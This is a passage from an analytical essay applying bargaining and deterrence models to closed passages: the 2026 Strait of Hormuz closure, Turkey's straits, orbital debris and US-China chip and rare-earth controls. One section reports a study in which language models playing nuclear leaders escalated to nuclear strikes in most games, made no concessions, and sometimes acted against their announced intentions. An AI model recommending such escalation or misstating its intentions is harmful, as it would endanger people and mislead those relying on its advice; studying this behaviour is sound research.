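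Limited retaliation also favours the side with the more precise weapons. In 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed a version of it for nuclear war, and the Soviet government replied that no nuclear war could stay limited. Slantchev thinks the Soviets had a bargaining reason to say so, because with their many inaccurate missiles they could threaten massive destruction but not careful reprisals.

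### Why the shut-out side may still give way

The figures of 7 and 23 percent come from treating the crisis as a single gamble. In a long crisis, A collects 4 in every period while B collects nothing, so delay hurts B more. The table shows the longest each side would hold out if it knew the other would then give way, with the same risk of ruin in each period.

| Risk of ruin per period | A, which closed the passage | B, which it shut out |
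|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Indefinitely | 17 periods |
| 1% | 13 periods | 12 periods |
| 2% | 4 periods | 8 periods |
| 5% | 1 period | 3 periods |

At 2 percent or more B can outlast A, but at 1 percent A can just outlast B, and at 0.5 percent A never has to give way. B therefore has a reason to make the crisis sharp and short. But a government that raises the danger quickly has less time to notice that it has misjudged that danger.

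B's advantage also depends on each side knowing how much risk the other will accept. Slantchev disputes the claim that the side willing to run the greater risk will prevail. A less determined side can bluff, and if B thinks the chance that A will never reopen is above 81 percent, B will give up even when A would have relented. In Powell's models of brinkmanship from the late 1980s, each side can either give way or raise the risk without knowing the other's limit, and the more resolute side also does not always win.

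A reputation for resolve can even hurt the side that has it. Slantchev explains that if everyone knows B is determined, a hesitant A is less likely to close the passage. When B does see a closure, it then has more reason to think A is stubborn and less reason to resist. A hesitant A that foresees this may decide that closing the passage is worth a try.

Leaders may also lose office for backing down. If A's leaders would lose the equivalent of 25 by reopening the passage, in addition to the 10 that A gives up, their critical risk rises from 7 to 25 percent, just above B's. Domestic pressure on B's leaders has the opposite effect. A government that has promised its voters never to reopen the passage has used Ellsberg's technique of putting up a forfeit, perhaps without meaning to.

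B also loses its advantage if A hardly needs the passage. Suppose most of A's trade goes another way, so that sharing the passage is worth only 0.5 per period to A, but excluding B is valuable enough that closing the passage is still worth 4. A would then lose 35 rather than 10 by reopening, and its critical risk would again be 25 percent. A would also have little to fear from a counter-closure, so B's ordinary threat to close the passage in return would fail along with its extraordinary threat of mutual ruin.

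All these percentages come from invented payoffs, and calculating them at all is open to a more general objection. *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, in Military Strategy Magazine, objects to Schelling's ideas about bargaining and coercion on grounds taken from the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz, who distrusted theories that favoured one cause of success over others such as chance, fear and passion. This is a good reason not to treat a critical risk of 23 percent as a forecast, but a weaker reason to reject the comparison, since a government that has lost its supplies will probably accept more danger than one that merely enjoys having a strait to itself.

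### How a closure makes a strike more tempting

So far, B has used the risk of war to get the passage reopened. But the closure also gives B more reason to attack. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg compared striking with waiting, by which he meant the best available alternative to an all-out attack. The closure makes waiting worse for B but leaves the value of a strike at 150p − 100.

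If peace is worth V, a side that does not fear attack will strike once p exceeds (100 + V)/150. With the passage open, V is 30 and the threshold is 0.87, as found earlier. The last column below gives the result of the earlier calculation about fear for a side with a 60 percent chance of disarming its rival.

| State of the passage | Value of peace | Disarming chance above which the side strikes unprovoked | Fear of attack above which it strikes, at p = 0.6 |
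|---|---|---|---|
| The side has it to itself | 40 | 0.93 | 36% |
| Open to both | 30 | 0.87 | 31% |
| Closed to both | 10 | 0.73 | 18% |
| The side is shut out | 0 | 0.67 | 10% |

A selective closure therefore makes A more content with peace and B less so. If A judges B's mood by its own, it will underestimate the growing danger.

For some values of p, this danger keeps the passage open. Suppose each side has a 75 percent chance of disarming the other. A strike is then worth 12.5 to B, which is less than the 30 it gets from an open passage but more than the 0 it gets when A shuts it out. B would therefore attack if A closed the passage, so A leaves it open. A's critical risk is 7 percent, so even a one-in-fourteen chance that B would attack is enough to deter it.

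Now suppose that both sides put their missiles on submarines and p falls to 0.5. B would no longer attack over a closure, so A can close the passage. This is an example of Snyder's paradox. The safer forces still reduce the danger of war, even though B loses the passage. When p is 0.75 and the passage is open, either side would strike if it saw at least a 13 percent chance of being attacked. When p is 0.5, B would strike only if it saw at least a 25 percent chance, even after A has closed the passage.

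Closure can also make a harmless level of suspicion dangerous. In the earlier example based on Schelling, false alarms raise each side's chance of attacking by mistake from 5 percent to 7.5 and finally to 10. If p is 0.62 and the passage is open, a side strikes only if its fear exceeds 28 percent, so the two sides alarm each other somewhat and then stop. If B is shut out, its threshold is 7 percent, and the first rise, to 7.5 percent, crosses it.

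### When the passage supplies the deterrent

Some passages support a country's deterrent as well as its trade. The country may need imported parts to maintain its missiles, or satellites in a shared orbit to warn it of an attack. Closing such a passage changes p itself, and the victim has to judge how long it can still retaliate.

Suppose A has a 30 percent chance of disarming B when it closes the passage, and the chance rises by 5 percentage points per period as B's equipment wears out. A has the passage to itself, so it will not strike until its chance exceeds 93 percent, which happens after thirteen periods. B can foresee this, so its future under the closure is worth about −25 today, the present value of ruin thirteen periods from now, instead of 0. B will therefore strike if its own chance of disarming A is above 50 percent, rather than 67 percent. In a crisis short of war, B will accept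 a 43 percent risk of ruin to reopen the passage, rather than 23 percent.

B's motive for attacking is preventive, in the sense used earlier, and it gets stronger with time. One period before A is ready to strike, B would attack even if its chance of success were only 7 percent. If A understands this, it has a strong reason to keep the passage open, or at least to let through the parts that B's deterrent needs. But B would have to trust A to keep supplying those parts, and A would have to trust B to use them only for its deterrent.

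A stockpile of spare parts helps B by delaying the decline. With a delay of twenty periods, the prospect of ruin is worth only about −3 today, and B's threshold for striking returns to about 0.65. Reserves of parts for retaliatory forces give B time to negotiate without giving either side a new reason to close the passage, whereas reserves of ordinary goods can make a closure more likely.

There is much less time if A disables B's warning satellites. B may lose no trade, so its threshold at p = 0.6 stays at 31 percent. But its estimate of the chance of attack may pass 31 percent within minutes, because an attacker would probably blind B's satellites before launching. Even if A meant only to show resolve, B cannot tell that apart from preparation for an attack.

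Slantchev describes a similar problem in July 1914. Russia wanted to threaten Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany, and had a plan to mobilize only in the south. But its railway schedules made it impossible to turn a partial mobilization into a full one, so the partial plan would have left Russia exposed to a German attack. Russia therefore ordered full mobilization as a precaution. Germany's plan required it to invade Belgium within two days of starting to mobilize, so it had almost no time to find out whether the Russian move was only a precaution.

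### Simulated crises between language models

Great powers have never exchanged nuclear strikes, so none of this can be checked against a real exchange. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, looked for evidence in simulated crises between AI language models. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities.

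Nuclear threats rarely made opponents back off. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions and after 18 percent of actions at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike. A separate count in Payne's appendix shows de-escalation in 4 of 28 cases, or 14 percent, after nuclear use. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for concessions, and the most accommodating move was a return to the positions held before the crisis.

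Some of the results resemble brinkmanship as Schelling described it. When a model took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with something more extreme, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. GPT-5.2 twice launched an all-out nuclear attack that it had not chosen. In one of those games it had chosen only a final warning. Gemini cultivated a reputation for unpredictability, much like Ellsberg's technique of appearing irrational, and won only 4 of its 12 games against the other models.

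GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. In one of these, over rare-earth deposits, the side holding more territory after turn 15 would get the whole concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. This fits the theory of repeated games, in which restraint depends on expecting future rounds, although Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the open-ended ones.

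The 25 percent figure is poor evidence of how real governments would respond, mainly because of the game's rules. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a side that gained enough won. All-out nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. A side that launched alone could win, without any penalty comparable to the −100 that makes retaliation a deterrent in the passage model. Some instructions also pushed the models toward attack. One scenario included a warning that failing to strike first meant certain destruction.

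The instructions cannot fully explain the models' behavior, since the three models behaved very differently under the same ones. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities. The 268 actions came from only 21 games, so they are not independent tests. To tell whether nuclear threats had any effect, one would also have to compare the 25 percent with how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves.

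The simulations are better evidence about the models, or at least about those three versions, which newer ones have since replaced. A government that wanted a model's advice on a closed strait would learn little from seeing it stay calm in an exercise with no deadline. It would also need to see what the model recommended when supplies were due to run out within days.

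## Two physical passages: the Strait of Hormuz and low Earth orbit

Until early 2026, about a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz, which lies between Iran and Oman and is 34 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Within hours, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had closed the strait to shipping. In early December Iran still said the strait was closed.

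The crisis is a useful test of the closure game because it is good evidence about how a closure works and why it is hard to end. It is weak evidence about whether fear of mutual ruin would prevent one, because Iran and the United States are a poor match for A and B. Only the United States had nuclear weapons and a large navy, so the two did not both have a decisive capability. They were already at war when Iran closed the strait, whereas A and B choose while still at peace. The United States also exports a great deal of oil and hardly needed the strait for its own trade, so the closure affected it mostly through world prices and through allies such as Japan and South Korea.

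### A closure with exceptions

Daily traffic through the Strait of Hormuz fell from around 150 ships to fewer than 20, according to *Lessons from the Strait of Hormuz crisis*, an essay by Adhikari, a public policy student at Oxford. Iran did this without a physical barrier, by attacking some ships and boarding others, and the cost of insurance probably kept many more away. Just before the war, insurers had raised the charge for one passage from 0.125 percent of a ship's value to between 0.2 and 0.4 percent. By 9 March the rate had risen four- to sixfold in a week. At 2 percent, the owner of a $100 million tanker would pay $2 million per passage.

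The United States offered shipowners insurance through a government agency, but this had little effect. Ladnier, in *Conflict-Driven Chokepoint Disruptions*, a Council on Foreign Relations guide for American policymakers, explains that the insurance covered only the strait, although the waters next to it were dangerous too. It also excluded deaths and environmental damage.

Iran soon began making exceptions. In late March it let through some ships from China, Russia, India, Pakistan and several other countries, and charged some ships up to $2 million. Adhikari reports that Iran at first admitted only ships without direct American or Israeli ties, and that French- and Japanese-linked ships later got through. According to Iran, swindlers then sold forged transit documents for cryptocurrency. In May Iran set up an agency, the Persian Gulf Strait Authority, to issue permits.

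The toll was small compared with the cargo's value. A very large tanker carries about two million barrels, so a $2 million toll came to about a dollar a barrel when oil cost around $100. Few shippers would have stayed away to save that much. Unlike the toll-keepers on the Rhine, Iran was mainly deciding who could pass safely, and the revenue was secondary.

Ladnier argues that drones and missiles have replaced mines as the preferred weapons for closing a strait, because they let the attacker choose its targets. Iran used both, but its drones let it threaten other countries' tankers while its own kept sailing.

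Adhikari instead calls the strait a "reflexive chokepoint", where a state that exploits its control immediately harms itself because it depends on the same route. Iran did depend on it, since about 90 percent of its capacity to export crude oil was on Kharg Island, inside the Gulf. But a partial closure does much less harm to the state that imposes it than a total one. Adhikari accepts that Iran could not withstand a total closure and restricted traffic instead, and Ladnier reports that Iranian oil kept moving until the United States stopped it. For the first six weeks, Iran was therefore closer to the model's payoff of 4, for a side that closes the passage alone, than to the 1 that each side gets when both close it.

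### The blockade in return

Talks in Islamabad between the two governments failed on 12 April, during a ceasefire. The next day the US Navy began stopping ships going to or from Iranian ports, but left other traffic alone. Ladnier thinks Iran had little reason to negotiate before the blockade, and recommends that American policymakers consider one early in any similar crisis.

Later events support only part of that advice. The first blockade lasted about nine weeks and ended with a memorandum that both presidents signed on 17 June, but the truce quickly broke down. On 20 June Iran said it had closed the strait again because Israel was still attacking southern Lebanon. In early July it struck several merchant ships, and on 14 July the United States restored the blockade. In October the American military command for the region said the second blockade had halted Iran's crude exports, but almost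 five months after that blockade began, Iran had not reopened the strait.

In the passage model, the threat of a counter-closure can deter a closure, but carrying it out may not end one, because once both sides have closed the passage, neither gains by reopening it alone. Something like this happened in April, when Iran announced on the 17th that commercial ships could pass freely as long as a truce in Lebanon lasted. The United States kept its blockade, and Iran restored its restrictions a day later. Each government could reasonably say that it was responding to the other. A staged reopening by both sides, with each able to check on the other, might have worked better than an offer from one side.

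The model has no counterpart to Israel. Iran treated Israeli attacks in Lebanon as a breach of its agreement with the United States, although American forces had not carried them out. In the model, an accident that looks like a closure can start a cycle of retaliation. In practice, an ally's independent decision can apparently do the same. A promise to keep a passage open is less reliable if a third party can cause it to fail.

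Iran's terms for reopening the strait also changed. In late August, MarineLink's *Iran Outlines Terms for Restoring Hormuz Shipping* (2026) quoted a Revolutionary Guards spokesman demanding compensation, the removal of sanctions, and an end to the blockade. A month later, Hafezi's *Iran ready to reopen Strait of Hormuz if US eases military pressure* (2026) reported a milder offer from a senior official, who said Iran could reopen the strait within seven days if the United States eased its military pressure and lifted the blockade.

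By December Iran's list of conditions was longer. Shafaq News' *Iran's Rezaei rejects concessions on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that Iran had recently offered to reopen the strait within 48 hours if the United States met seven conditions. Besides lifting the blockade and sanctions and paying compensation, the United States would have to withdraw its forces from around Iran, halt its threats, end the war against Iran and its regional allies, and release frozen Iranian assets. On 1 December President Trump said he no longer needed a peace agreement, according to Sputnik's *Iran Will Not Make Concessions to US on Opening Strait of Hormuz* (2026), from Russian state media. Three days later Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said there would be "No exceptions. No discounts."

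Most of these conditions concern matters other than shipping. The strait had become Iran's main bargaining tool in the whole war, so the United States could no longer get it reopened just by letting Iran use it again. Iran's officials may also have disagreed, which would explain why the September offer was milder than the one in August.

Ladnier's example of force ending a closure is from 1987 and 1988, when the United States, after seven months of preparation, put eleven Kuwaiti tankers under its own flag and escorted them through the Gulf. When an Iranian mine damaged an American warship, US forces destroyed about half of Iran's operational navy, and Iran backed down. Ladnier attributes this partly to the American attack being restrained enough to leave Iran a way out of further fighting. This is only one case, and Iran relied more then on ships, which the Americans could find and sink.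 Cheap drones are probably easier to replace than ships.

### How closed is the strait?

The United States and Iran disagree about whether the strait is closed. The American military says its escorted lanes are open and clear of mines, while Iran warns that ships using them without its permission will meet with an "incident". The available ship counts can't be used to settle the question because they cover different kinds of traffic.

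According to the Joint Maritime Information Center, a naval body that advises merchant ships, about 138 ships a day passed through the strait in 2025, and about 32 a day crossed with American help from 22 to 25 November 2026 (Khaleej Times, *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?*, 2026). A tracking website that counts only ships broadcasting their position found far fewer (International Business Times, *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*). The data company Kpler's preliminary estimate for mid-October, which measured oil instead of ships, was much higher.

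| Measure | Before the war | Late 2026 | Share of pre-war level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships per day (2026 figure counts only US-assisted crossings) | 138 | 32 | 23% |
| Ships per day that broadcast their position | 84.8 | 5.4 | 6% |
| Oil per day, including transfers between ships just outside the strait | About 17 million barrels | 14 million barrels | 82% |

The lowest figure is misleading because many tankers switch off the transponders that broadcast their position. In the Reuters report *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*, Florence Tan (2026) counted only a dozen visible commodity ships on a September weekend, but added that Gulf producers were still exporting oil on tankers that could not be tracked by transponder.

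The American military says that over 4,000 ships have crossed under its protection in recent months, carrying 2 billion barrels of crude. That is about 29 days' worth of ships at the 2025 rate, but about 100 days' worth of oil at the pre-war rate of 20 million barrels a day that Adhikari gives. (Kpler's lower pre-war figure probably covers fewer products.) The difference suggests that oil has recovered much more than other trade. However, the United States is a combatant, and Iran disputes its figures. A Guards spokesman attributed the recovery in supplies to pipelines and oil from strategic reserves.

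The crossing remains dangerous. Khaleej Times reports that 17 tankers were struck between 1 and 26 November. If about 35 ships a day crossed with American help throughout, roughly one crossing in fifty ended in a strike. The true rate may be lower, since some tankers cross without help and are not counted. Most of the ships in the latest attacks continued their journeys, but a crew member of another vessel died.

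Other routes have also weakened Iran's position. Adhikari estimated that Saudi and Emirati pipelines could carry 3.5 to 5.5 million barrels a day around the strait, less than a third of the strait's normal flow. Iraq, Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain had no real alternative, and Gulf producers cut output by at least 10 million barrels a day as their storage tanks filled. The International Energy Agency's members released 400 million barrels from their reserves, equal to twenty days of normal traffic. But by mid-October, Kpler put total Middle Eastern oil exports by all routes slightly above their pre-war level.

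The two sides have partly changed places. In March Iran used the strait while shutting others out. By autumn much of the Gulf's oil was getting through, but Iran's was not. As the calculation of critical risk showed, a side that is shut out will usually accept more risk to change its situation. This may be why Iran kept attacking ships after the closure had begun to do it more harm than good.

### Which assumption failed in 2016

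Ten years earlier, Al-Ubaydli applied game theory to the same question in *Iran's Threat to Block Hormuz* (2016) and judged a closure highly unlikely. He was an economist at a research centre in Bahrain, writing on a London School of Economics blog. He started from the familiar point that war is wasteful and argued that two sides fight only if they are unsure who would win.

Al-Ubaydli saw some uncertainty about American resolve. President Obama had not enforced his "red line" against chemical weapons in Syria, and the United States was becoming less dependent on Middle Eastern oil. But he thought Iran had strong reasons to keep the strait open anyway. Iran would lose the most from a closure, and its ally Iraq would suffer too. China and India, which relied on oil from the Gulf, would be angry. Iran could also lose the foreign investment and sanctions relief that the recent nuclear agreement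 had made possible. He concluded that Iran's threats were empty, though making them did Iran little harm and might still achieve something.

The easiest assumption to fault is that a closure would stop Iran's own exports. An indiscriminate closure would have done so, but Iran closed the strait selectively and avoided much of that loss for six weeks. It also let some Chinese and Indian ships through, which presumably reduced the anger Al-Ubaydli expected.

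But this does not explain why Iran waited until 2026. The United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018, so Iran lost most of what it stood to gain from good behaviour. Israel and Iran fought a twelve-day air war in 2025. The strait stayed open through both, although Iran already had drones. The difference in February 2026 was the scale of the attack, which killed Iran's leader and may have convinced his successors that they were fighting for their government's survival.

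In the model, that fear and a selective closure combine to make closing the strait more attractive. Suppose each period is a week, and Iran expects six weeks of sole use before the United States answers with its own closure. Keeping the strait open is then worthwhile only if the discount factor is at least 0.83. The model's factor of 0.9 is high enough, but if the government sees more than about a 7.5 percent chance of falling in any given week, its effective factor drops below 0.83 and it closes the strait. If it expected an answer after one week, it would close the strait only if it put that chance above 63 percent.

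So the most important mistake was probably the assumption that Iran had a future worth protecting. Al-Ubaydli compared closure with a peace in which investment was about to arrive, but in 2026 Iran was comparing it with being bombed while other countries kept shipping oil through the strait. The model also supports Ladnier's advice about early blockades better than the later history does, because the expectation of an early response can help keep a passage open, even though the response itself may not reopen one.

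Al-Ubaydli's general theory did better than his forecast. Before the war, American military chiefs reportedly warned Trump that Iran might close the strait. He reportedly replied that Iran would probably give in first, and that American forces could reopen the strait if it did not. Iran evidently expected to hold out. In Al-Ubaydli's account, this kind of disagreement, with each side confident that the other is weak, leads to war. Iran had also repeatedly threatened to close the strait since at least 2011 without doing so, which may have made the threat easy to dismiss. The threat turned out to be real this time, but it did not deter the attack.

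### Turkey's straits

The Bosporus and the Dardanelles, which link the Mediterranean to the Black Sea, have had a more settled history. Under the Montreux Convention of 1936, Turkey controls both straits but must let merchant ships of every country pass in peacetime. It may charge them only for specified services, such as lighthouses and health inspections. The rules for warships are stricter, especially for countries without a Black Sea coast, which may keep only a limited tonnage in that sea, for no more than 21 days.

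When Turkey is neutral in a war, merchant ships keep their right of passage, but Turkey must turn back the warring countries' warships unless the ships are returning to their bases. Turkey applied this rule in February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

For most of the convention's history, the two main rivals with an interest in the straits were the United States and the Soviet Union. Turkey controlled the straits, so neither rival could close the passage to the other without fighting Turkey or persuading it. In the model's terms, neither A nor B could choose "close" alone. Turkey turned to the West after the Soviet Union demanded a share in the defence of the straits in 1946, and it joined NATO in 1952. Yet it continued to let Soviet warships through. It probably had more to gain from enforcing rules that both blocs could accept than from giving the Soviet Union a reason to seize the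 straits.

The convention protects passage only through the straits, so a neutral gatekeeper can keep a strait open while another state blocks the rest of the route. Ladnier recalls that Russia blockaded Ukraine's grain exports from inside the Black Sea in 2022. A United Nations agreement restored some shipments until Russia withdrew from it in July 2023.

Hormuz has no such gatekeeper. The law of the sea gives ships a right of passage through international straits that bordering countries cannot suspend, but Adhikari notes that Iran has not ratified the relevant treaty and disputes that the rule binds it. The United States is not a party to the treaty either. Oman is the obvious candidate for Turkey's role, since it shares the strait and has often carried messages between the two governments. In August the Revolutionary Guards said that Iran and Oman had agreed on how to share control of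 the strait and its revenues, though another source told Reuters that they were still working on the details. A joint toll might be lower than two separate ones, for the reasons Cournot gave, but Iran would still be both a gatekeeper and a party to the war.

### A passage nobody can close selectively

Low Earth orbit extends from about 160 to about 2,000 kilometres above the Earth. Most satellites operate there, and it is also a passage, since anything bound for the Moon or beyond must cross it. Debris could close it to everyone at once, because fragments spread around the Earth and can hit any country's spacecraft.

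Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), which the organization describes as a rough research note, estimates how much worse the debris would have to become before rockets could no longer get through. Most of the danger comes from pieces between a millimetre and a centimetre across. There are around 100 million of them, too small to track but large enough to destroy a spacecraft. The expected number of fatal collisions on one trip is

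E[C] = nσvT.

Here n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the area the rocket exposes to them, v is their speed relative to the rocket, and T is the time the rocket spends among them. Relative to the fragments, the rocket sweeps through a volume of σvT cubic metres, so the expected number of hits is nσvT. Forethought assumes that debris is spread evenly and that every hit by a dangerous fragment is fatal.

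It takes σ to be 100 square metres and T to be 500 seconds, enough to climb through a 1,000-kilometre layer at 2 kilometres per second. From the rate at which debris disables satellites, it estimates that about 10⁻¹¹ dangerous fragments cross each square metre every second, which is the value of n times v. The result is

E[C] = 10⁻¹¹ × 100 × 500 = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

or 5 in 10 million. One launch in two million would end in a fatal collision. The risk is so small because a rocket spends minutes in the layer, while a satellite stays for years.

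The debris could grow without anybody intending it. In *Kessler syndrome*, collisions produce fragments that cause more collisions. Forethought models the number of objects in orbit, N, with the equation

dN/dt = L − λN + βN²,

where t is time in years, L is the number of objects launched each year, λ is the share that leaves orbit, and β measures how readily collisions create new ones. The last term is squared because having twice as many objects allows four times as many pairs to collide. If L exceeds λ²/4β, the number never settles. With β at one in a million and λ at 5 percent, that limit is 625 launched objects a year, far below the roughly 3,000 of 2024. If 12 percent left orbit each year, the limit would be 3,600, and the number would level off at around 35,000, compared with about 20,000 at the start.

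Low Earth orbit could close without anyone choosing to close it. Each country gains from its own satellites but bears only part of the risk they add, so the orbit is a commons prone to overuse, unlike a river that is underused because it has too many toll-keepers. Removing dead satellites faster would help everyone, including those who paid nothing towards it. Forethought thinks people would notice a cascade of collisions beginning and respond. It puts the chance of an inadequate response to an imminent cascade by the end of the century at 25 percent, which it calls a wild guess.

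Forethought estimates how bad the aftermath might be by multiplying several pessimistic assumptions: that collisions make dangerous fragments 100 to 1,000 times more common, that further collisions grind them into the most harmful sizes, and that future launches add much more material. It then assumes a value near the bad end of the resulting range, where crossing the orbit is 500,000 times as dangerous as it is now, which raises E[C] to 0.25.

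The chance of crossing without a fatal hit is e raised to the power −E[C]. When E[C] is 0.25, this chance is about 78 percent, so a successful crossing takes 1.28 launches on average and costs about 28 percent more than a single launch. The table extends the same calculation.

| Expected fatal collisions per launch | Chance of getting through | Launches needed per success, on average |
|---|---|---|
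| 0.0000005 (today) | Almost 100% | 1 |
| 0.25 (pessimistic cascade) | 78% | 1.28 |
| 1 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 2.5 | 8% | 12 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 22,000 |

A tenfold increase from 0.25 to 2.5 turns a moderate extra cost into a severe one, and a further increase to 10 effectively closes the passage. The conclusion that a cascade would leave the passage open therefore depends on estimates that Forethought acknowledges could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A 28 percent higher cost might be acceptable for cargo, but few governments would send a crew on a trip with a 22 percent chance of destruction.

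Satellites would fare far worse than rockets in the same cascade. Forethought expects a typical satellite to face fatal collisions at a rate of about 100 a year, so it would last only three or four days. Low Earth orbit could therefore become unusable for satellites while rockets could still pass through it. Countries would lose satellites that observe the ground and check compliance with arms-control treaties. Forethought says they would also lose satellites that detect missile launches, and thinks this might make a first strike look more attractive. Many of the American warning satellites are in much higher orbits and would probably survive at first, but their replacements would have to pass through the debris.

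### Leaving first and closing the way behind

Closing a passage to everyone usually hurts the side that closes it, unless that side has already gone through. Forethought considers a country or other actor that first sends robotic spacecraft to the Moon or further, where they can gather resources and build an industry without help from Earth. It then fills low Earth orbit with debris so that nobody can follow. If this robotic settlement has enough time to grow, it might become able to keep everyone else out of space permanently.

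In the passage model's terms, the settlement is a bypass. Its owner no longer needs the passage but its rivals still do, so debris that would strike any spacecraft in effect closes the passage only to the rivals. This possibility also gives rivals a reason to hurry. A country that sees another about to establish a self-sufficient settlement may fear that the passage will be closed once the settlement is established, even if the other country only wants to mine the Moon.

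Forethought expects the plan to fail, first because better shielding should stop the debris. At these speeds, a thin outer sheet can shatter a small fragment into a cloud that spreads out before hitting a second wall. A two-gram fragment at 10 kilometres per second carries as much energy as about 24 grams of TNT. An aluminium wall about 0.66 centimetres thick, placed 20 centimetres behind the sheet, should stop such a fragment, and the walls of rocket tanks are already around half a centimetre thick. Without the outer sheet, the wall would have to be about 4.6 centimetres thick, making it much heavier.

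Shielding can be added to the collision formula by dividing it by s, the factor by which protection reduces fatal hits:

E[C] = nσvT/s.

If E[C] would otherwise be 10, protection that stops nine in ten dangerous hits lowers it to 1, and the launches needed per success fall from 22,000 to fewer than three. To keep the risk constant, protection has to improve only in proportion to the amount of debris, while the number of unprotected launches needed grows exponentially. Forethought thinks even a hundredfold improvement is feasible. The International Space Station has shielding and has been in use for more than two decades. This is encouraging but imperfect evidence, because its crew can repair it and it flies below the worst of the debris.

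The second obstacle is detection. Filling an orbit would require many launches from sites that are hard to hide, and launch companies already inspect their payloads. Forethought recommends stronger inspections because a determined government could probably still conceal a lot today. A side operating from the Moon would be harder to inspect or stop, but Forethought considers this much less practical.

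Other countries could also resist by sabotaging the launch sites or sending up their own spacecraft before the way closed. Those spacecraft would only need to delay or disable the first settlement. A side strong enough to defeat everyone who tried to stop it could probably dominate the Earth directly and would have little need for debris. The fragments also fall out of orbit in time, the smallest within days or months, so the side closing the passage would have to keep replacing them while under attack.

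This last argument is weaker if the state closing orbit has nuclear forces that would survive a first strike. Its rivals might hesitate to bomb its launch sites for fear of nuclear retaliation. If they expected to lose access to space permanently, they would probably accept a substantial risk of war to prevent it. But they would have to decide quickly, before they could be sure whether the first launches were the start of a closure or part of an ordinary construction programme.

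## Chips and rare earths: two rivals who each hold a chokepoint

The United States and China resemble A and B more closely than the United States and Iran do. Both have nuclear forces that could probably retaliate after an attack, and both are trying to build AI that might give its first owner a decisive advantage. Each also needs something the other can withhold. The United States and its allies control the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. China controls most of the refining of rare earths, a group of metals used in products from smartphones to fighter jets.

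With chips and rare earths, each rival holds its own chokepoint instead of sharing one. A government that stops selling its product to the rival can still use it, so every closure is selective, but the rival can respond by withholding something else. The passage table still applies as long as each side gains more from denying its rival the product than it loses in sales.

In 2024, China accounted for 60 percent of the mined output and 91 percent of the refined output of the rare earths used in magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China also produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in semiconductors. On the other side, only the Dutch company ASML can build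 the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and American pressure on Europe has kept those machines out of China.

### How supply networks became weapons

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call the use of such dependence *weaponized interdependence*. Farrell told Krugman (2026), in *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence*, that the idea grew out of a book about privacy disputes between America and Europe. Their research had led them to SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for transfers.

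"Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 paper by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, argues that global networks tend to form around a few hubs, which gives power to any state with legal authority over a hub. The state can watch what passes through, as American officials did with SWIFT's records after the attacks of September 2001, or it can shut its rivals out. But shutting a rival out also ends the surveillance, because the rival no longer sends anything through the hub.

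Farrell and Newman wrote in *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that the United States exploited its chokepoints alone for over two decades, but that other powers now have chokepoints too. In the passage model, this change reduces the value of a closure to A from 40, when B can never answer it, to 13, when B can.

### The controls of 2025 and the truce

The United States imposed broad restrictions on chip sales to China in October 2022. A year later, it tightened them to cover chips that companies such as Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*, a compilation of news reports. After a further round of US restrictions, China responded in December 2024 by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

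A trade war began in early 2025, when President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods. China replied with its own tariffs and, in April, with export controls on seven rare earths. Tariffs were heading towards 150 percent before both sides paused, according to Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended* (2026). In October, China greatly widened its rare-earth controls and added others on lithium batteries and industrial diamonds. Trump then threatened a new 100 percent tariff.

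On 30 October 2025, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025) reports the White House's account of the terms. China would suspend the October controls for a year, drop its investigations of American chip companies, and buy soybeans again. The United States would cancel the threatened tariff, cut another from 20 to 10 percent, and roll back a recent expansion of its curbs on Chinese companies.

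The two sides' earlier controls were less clearly settled. The White House said China would issue general licences that in effect removed the April controls, while Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) reported that China had kept those controls as leverage. A year later, American officials were still complaining about Chinese compliance on rare earths. China did not gain access to Nvidia's best chips, but Trump allowed sales of the H200, one step below them, and his administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

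### What replaced the truce

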